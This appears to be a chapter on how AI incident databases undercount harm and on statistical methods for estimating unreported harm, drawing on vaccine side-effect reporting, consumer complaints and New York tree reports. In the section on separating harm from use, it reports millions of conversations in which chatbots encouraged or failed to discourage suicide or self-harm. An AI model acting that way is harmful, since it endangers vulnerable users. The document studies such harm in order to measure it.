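When people have a right to complain, only those who use it appear in the records. Public incident databases have a similar gap because most of their content comes from the news. Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate what is missing, mostly borrowed from public health and city services, where officials have long worked with incomplete reports. These methods can be very useful when there are at least a few reports to work from, but they are of little use when there are none.

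### Where the databases get their cases

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, who send in links, mostly to news articles. Its editors check that each article describes harm or near harm involving AI, and group articles about the same event. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors submit incidents they have read about. By mid-2026, 123 named people had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, automates the work for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A news platform supplies clusters of articles, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and irrelevant stories.

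The AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents in mid-2026, while the OECD monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Part of the difference is double counting, because the monitor processes news in four-day windows and an article published a week after the first can become a separate incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm from 2025, they found 77 matching entries, of which three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

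A count of entries can also greatly understate the number of cases of harm. A language model estimated that the AI Incident Database's 12 matching entries for the same year represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, almost all of them from two entries about general patterns. There is no agreement on whether harm that one model does to many people is one incident or many, a question that *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved.

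Coverage is also very uneven between countries. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examined the 905 cases that a third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, held in May 2024. The United States accounted for 424 of them, Britain for 59 and China for 53, together almost 60% of the total. India had 21. Relative to population, the repository had more than 80 times as many American cases as Indian ones. Americans probably used more AI, but differences in news coverage and language seem more likely to explain most of the gap. The number of entries also doesn't show how many people were harmed, since a single Indian entry could cover everyone in Telangana who lost a ration card.

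The AI Incident Database took its articles most often from the *Guardian*, the Verge and the *New York Times*. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes that the database's most prolific contributors were its current or former editors. Cases can also arrive late, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an average reporting delay of 170 days for the 75 incidents involving self-driving cars.

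Companies usually do not respond to entries either. The editors began recording official responses from developers and deployers in early 2023, and by March 2025 they had one for only 5.8% of the incidents added since. Xiao and colleagues found a much higher rate, 51%, in another repository, probably because they counted communication of any kind. Richards and colleagues also found few or no formal responses to incidents in which a large technology company had both built and deployed the system, even though it was clear who was responsible.

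### Separating harm from use

If the number of recorded incidents doubles, AI may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or journalists may be paying more attention. Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to separate these explanations:

1. Write a precise question that states who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period.
2. Estimate the harm and the exposure separately for two periods, from official data if there are any, then from partial sources, and failing that from experts.
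3. Compare the two trends, to see whether harm is growing faster or more slowly than use.
4. Decline to answer if the experts cannot agree, or if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

Their main example is American users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. No company publishes the number of these conversations, so they combined OpenAI's figures with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots.

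| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% |

The chatbots became safer per conversation, but 1.6 million more conversations went badly. Mengesha and colleagues classify this as "mitigating", but after accounting for uncertainty, they give that label a probability of only about 59%. The totals are probably too high, because the failure rates come from OpenAI's tests on especially challenging conversations. The researchers also treat every chatbot as if it were ChatGPT. An error that stays the same in both years would not affect the trend much, so the method compares periods instead of relying on totals.

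That advantage disappears if people become more or less willing to report. In Myanmar, many Facebook users stopped reporting after their reports were repeatedly rejected, and a fall in reports for that reason would look like progress.

The fourth step matters most for people whom developers do not hear from. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, and they count that as a finding because it identifies data that someone needs to collect. By the same rule, a developer with no complaints in Hausa and no other evidence about its Hausa answers would have to record "unclassifiable" instead of zero. Abraham and colleagues have a similar category, "no evidenced occurrence", for harms that nobody has yet observed. They also found statistical models alone inadequate for classifying harms, so they recommend that expert panels make the final judgement.

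### Collecting reports about one system

Incident databases collect news about AI of every kind. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, revised in June 2026, proposes public reporting schemes that each cover a single system, such as one chatbot or one lending algorithm. A scheme has five parts:

- an affected population, whose members can all send reports, and which can include loan applicants or the relatives of a chatbot's users;
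- an administrator, which may be the developer, a deployer or an outside body such as a regulator;
- reports, in which people describe particular experiences with the system;
- aggregation, which means combining the reports over time to find patterns in how the system behaves;
- a condition for action, so that certain patterns lead the administrator to do something about them.

According to the proposal, no such scheme for AI is known to be in mainstream use yet. A hospital system has tried something similar with software that writes up medical appointments. Clinicians sent in comments on the software's mistakes, and researchers grouped the comments and found types of error that could affect patients' safety. The patients were not asked to report mistakes, although the mistakes were in their records.

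In Telangana, the affected population would have been everyone whose ration card the state had cancelled or refused. A court or a non-profit could have collected their card numbers and the reasons officials gave. The state could have agreed beforehand to stop refusing people cards for supposedly owning a car if, say, 20 of the first 100 families to complain turned out not to own one. Bismillah Bee's complaint would then have counted towards a decision about the software as well as one about her own card.

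The proposal draws on older schemes. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports of possible side effects. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau runs a database of complaints about banks and lenders. The non-profit Mozilla used a browser extension, RegretsReporter, to study YouTube's recommendations in 2020 and 2021. In 2025 Longpre and colleagues proposed a scheme for disclosing flaws in AI, with a standard worksheet for describing a flaw.

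| Scheme | Who reports | What happens to the reports | What follows from a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAERS | Patients, health professionals and manufacturers | Federal agencies watch for side effects that come up unusually often | Further research and public warnings |
| Consumer complaints | Customers of financial companies | The bureau passes each complaint to the company, which has to respond | No known enforcement action or new law |
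| RegretsReporter | Volunteers who installed the extension | Mozilla calculated how often YouTube had recommended videos that people regretted watching | Publicity, but no change that YouTube acknowledged |
| Flaw disclosure | People who find a flaw | The recipient usually deals with each flaw separately | Not part of the scheme |

The consumer complaints could have been used to look for signs of wider harm, as VAERS reports are, since academics have found worrying patterns in them. But the bureau's procedure focuses on answering each person. For example, a bank might explain a refusal to one applicant without anyone noticing that it had refused everyone in her postcode.

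VAERS is the best model for reporting harm to people who don't know what caused it, because health professionals can file reports too. A patient who never connects an illness with a vaccine can still appear in the data if a doctor does. Teachers, social workers and legal aid offices could similarly report harms to people whom AI systems affect. RegretsReporter found that non-English speakers had the worst experience of YouTube's recommendations, but its data came only from people who had installed its browser extension.

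Flaw disclosure is better when one example is enough to prove a fault. For instance, a single careful report could show that Facebook's "report post" button in Myanmar left out the words above a photograph.

### What a group's share of reports can prove

Some groups report more readily than others, so a large number of reports from one group does not by itself prove that the system treats it worse. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, worked out what the numbers can prove anyway. The number of reports from a group equals the number of its members exposed to the system, times the share of them harmed, times the reports per case of harm. Dividing this by the same product for the whole population gives:

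share of reports ÷ share of exposure = relative harm × relative reporting rate

"Relative" means compared with the average for everyone exposed. The reporting rate here is the number of reports per case of harm, so it includes false reports.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the people exposed to a system but sends 30% of the reports, three times its share of the exposed population. If its members report harm at most twice as readily as average, they suffer harm at least 1.5 times as often as average. This conclusion requires only an upper limit on the group's reporting rate relative to the average.

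The result is very different if the same group sends only 0.5% of the reports:

| Group's share of reports | Its reporting rate, compared with average | Its rate of harm, compared with average |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 30% | the same | 3 times |
| 0.5% | the same | one twentieth |
| 0.5% | one twentieth | the same |
| 0.5% | one hundredth | 5 times |

The group could be unusually safe or seriously harmed. To conclude that it is safe, the developer would need to know that at least some minimum share of harms gets reported, and there may be no such minimum for people with no working way to complain. India's small share of the AIAAIC cases is equally hard to interpret.

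Dai and colleagues tested their method on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They went through the reports in order of arrival, looking for age and sex groups that sent more than twice their share. Depending on the statistical test, the method would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, between 22 February and 28 March 2021. Studies later confirmed that young men were the worst affected group.

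Checking after every report gives an administrator many chances to mistake luck for a pattern. One of the tests avoids this by imitating a gambler who bets that a group is sending too many reports. Suppose the group has 10% of the exposure, and the administrator wants to know whether it sends more than 20% of the reports. The gambler starts with $1. Each report from the group multiplies the money by 1.8, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If the group's true share is 20%, gains and losses balance on average. If it is much higher, the money tends to grow. (The actual test adjusts the size of the bets as reports come in.)

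In the vaccine study, the test flagged a group only when the $1 had grown to $290, which would happen by chance at most once in 290 attempts. With 29 groups, the chance of any false flag was therefore at most 10%.

The vaccine case was unusually favourable because doctors already suspected myocarditis, so the researchers knew what to search for, and because the US government publishes vaccination counts by age and sex. A chatbot's developer could produce similar figures for its users by language, and a welfare department could count its decisions by district. There is no obvious way to count the people exposed to harm from Grok's images, because anyone with a photograph online could be a target.

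### Repeat reports about the same problem

The formula would be more useful if developers could measure reporting rates. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) presents a way to do this from reports alone. It studies residents' reports to New York City's parks department about problems with street trees, such as a branch about to fall or roots breaking up a pavement. The department does not know when a problem began or which problems went unreported. But when it inspects a tree, it notes which reports were about the same problem.

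The first report establishes that the problem exists. The rate of further reports then shows how often people who come across it tell the city. To calculate this rate, the researchers counted further reports until an inspection, a repair or a fixed time limit, and divided the total by the days of observation.

Suppose the city follows ten damaged trees for ten days each after the first report, 100 days in all. If 30 further reports arrive, the rate is 0.3 a day for each tree. If reports arrive at random at a steady rate, the average wait for the first one is 1 divided by that rate, or about 3 days. If only two further reports arrive, the rate is 0.02 a day and the average wait is 50 days.

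The same assumption gives an estimate of how many problems go unreported. At 0.02 reports a day, a problem that lasts 30 days has about a 45% chance of producing at least one report, so for every 45 such problems the city knows about, it would miss about 55. At 0.3 reports a day, it would hear of practically all of them.

Liu and colleagues estimated that New York residents took an average of 2.2 days to report a typical hazardous tree in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For root, sewer and pavement problems, the averages were 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Reports tended to come faster from richer neighbourhoods and those with more white residents or college graduates, even for similar problems.

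Tropical Storm Isaias provided a good test in August 2020 because it damaged many trees at a known time. The researchers sorted the damaged trees into 30 groups by predicted delay. Each group's average predicted delay correlated strongly with its average actual delay (0.88), but the correlation for individual trees was only 0.20. The method is therefore good for comparing neighbourhoods but poor for predicting when somebody will report a particular tree.

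Meta could use the same approach for public posts. For each post that reviewers had confirmed as hate speech, it could count the reports received after the first, then compare the counts across languages. Counting reports per thousand views would be fairer than counting them per day, since some posts have a much larger audience. If posts in Burmese received a tenth as many further reports per view as similar posts in English, Meta would have good reason to think it was missing more of the harm in Burmese.

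The method does not suit private harm. Many strangers pass the same broken tree, but only one family receives a particular refusal letter, and usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer. The method also assumes that people report independently, but relatives who know about a harm may discuss it and send a single report.

### When nobody reports

The method cannot be used when there are no reports, because it counts from the first one. A developer that receives no reports may have caused no harm, or it may have caused 1,000 cases of harm that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a report. In the second case, it would still receive no reports about 90% of the time. Better statistics cannot separate the two possibilities, because both produce the same data.

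Surveys and field visits can estimate what share of harmed people complain, because they start from the people affected rather than from the reports. Suppose interviewers visit 1,000 randomly chosen families and find that a system has harmed 20 of them, one of which complained. The system harms about 2% of families, and about 5% of those harmed complain, though the second figure is imprecise because it is based on only 20 families. The developer could use that reporting rate to begin interpreting the complaints it receives from the same group.

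If the interviewers find no harm in 1,000 families, the true rate is probably below 0.3%. That would still allow for up to 3,000 cases among a million families. But unlike an absence of complaints, this finding would be evidence that harm is rare.

A survey will miss harm that people don't know about. A loan applicant can say that a bank refused her, but not whether its software misjudged her, so the interviewer would need to compare the bank's records with her circumstances. Surveys are also slow, and interviewers could hardly have worked in Tigray during the war. For harm that occurs in private, such as in a conversation about suicide, Mengesha and colleagues recommend combining surveys with the companies' own data.

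Field visits don't have to cover everyone. Liu and colleagues suggested that New York's inspectors look for problems themselves in areas where residents seldom report them, and the parks department was considering doing so. Developers could likewise spend more of their testing and interviewing budget on languages and regions they hear little from.

### False reports and organised campaigns

Anyone can send a false report, and people do organise to flood websites with bad reviews. Dai and colleagues give a second formula that allows for honest mistakes and a steady level of false reporting:

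share of the group harmed ≥ (A − F) ÷ (T − F)

A is the group's share of reports divided by its share of exposure. F is how often the group's unharmed members report compared with the average person exposed to the system, and T is the same ratio for its harmed members. T must be larger than F. Suppose unharmed members report as often as the average person and harmed members report twice as often. If the group reports 1.5 times as often as average, at least half its members must have been harmed. But if unharmed members might also report 1.5 times as often as average, the group could have that rate without any of its members having been harmed.

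A campaign of false reports can quickly change these rates, and it can hide harm as well as invent it. Suppose a scheme has 1,000 genuine reports, 300 of them from a group with 10% of the exposure. A company's supporters then send 2,000 false reports in the names of people outside the group. The group's share of reports falls from 30% to 10%, the same as its share of exposure, so the reports no longer suggest that the system harms the group disproportionately.

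The administrator can recover the group's share of genuine reports by checking a random sample. If it examines 100 of the 2,700 reports from outside the group and finds 26 genuine, it can estimate that about 700 of the 2,700 are real, which brings the group's share back to about 30%. Checking is easiest when a report includes something the administrator can look up, such as the reference number of a refused loan or a link to an altered picture. People without such evidence may still be telling the truth, so a report that nobody can confirm should not automatically count as false.

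One person who reports the same problem five times can also distort the results by making a neighbourhood seem to have five watchful residents. New York's parks department gave Liu and colleagues anonymised caller details so they could remove such repeats.

### Overload, privacy and administrators who do nothing

Sidhu and colleagues warn that inviting more reports creates more work, and that automated alerts take up reviewers' time. But they cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Companies that discouraged reports to save time could therefore miss many incidents.

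Reading a random sample of reports is enough to find a common fault. If 5% of 100,000 reports describe the same fault, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 50 of them. Sampling doesn't work for emergencies, since it would almost certainly have missed Abrham Meareg's reports about his father. Reports of threats to life need a separate queue in which somebody reads every one.

Privacy is harder to protect, because an administrator has to know who belongs to each group to compare them. A list of Rohingya who have complained about hate speech would endanger them if someone hostile obtained it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that removing names may not be enough, because attackers can sometimes identify people from the remaining details.

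However, the statistical test by Dai and colleagues uses only the groups to which each report's sender belongs. An administrator could store that information separately from names and accounts of what happened, and delete the names and accounts after checking them. Where even recording ethnicity would be risky, the administrator could record language or district instead, though the test might then miss discrimination within a district.

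An administrator may also find a pattern and do nothing. A developer can change its system but has reasons to keep quiet about faults. Outside groups can publish what they find, but they cannot change the system, and they also run out of money. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* mentions UberCheats, a defunct browser extension for checking drivers' pay.

It would help if a company published in advance the condition under which it would act, because outsiders could then see if it broke its promise. Publishing the condition could not force the company to act, but outside pressure has sometimes been enough. FairFare, which collected pay data from ride-hailing drivers, helped them organise and contributed to new legislation.

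A regulator would often be the best administrator, because it can require a company to respond. Bommasani and colleagues recommended a system for reporting AI harms in California and suggested that existing agencies could handle some of the harms it uncovered, perhaps without new AI-specific powers. A banking regulator, for example, might already be able to investigate a lender whose software kept refusing people from the same postcodes. It could also search the lender's records for people who had been unfairly refused but never complained.
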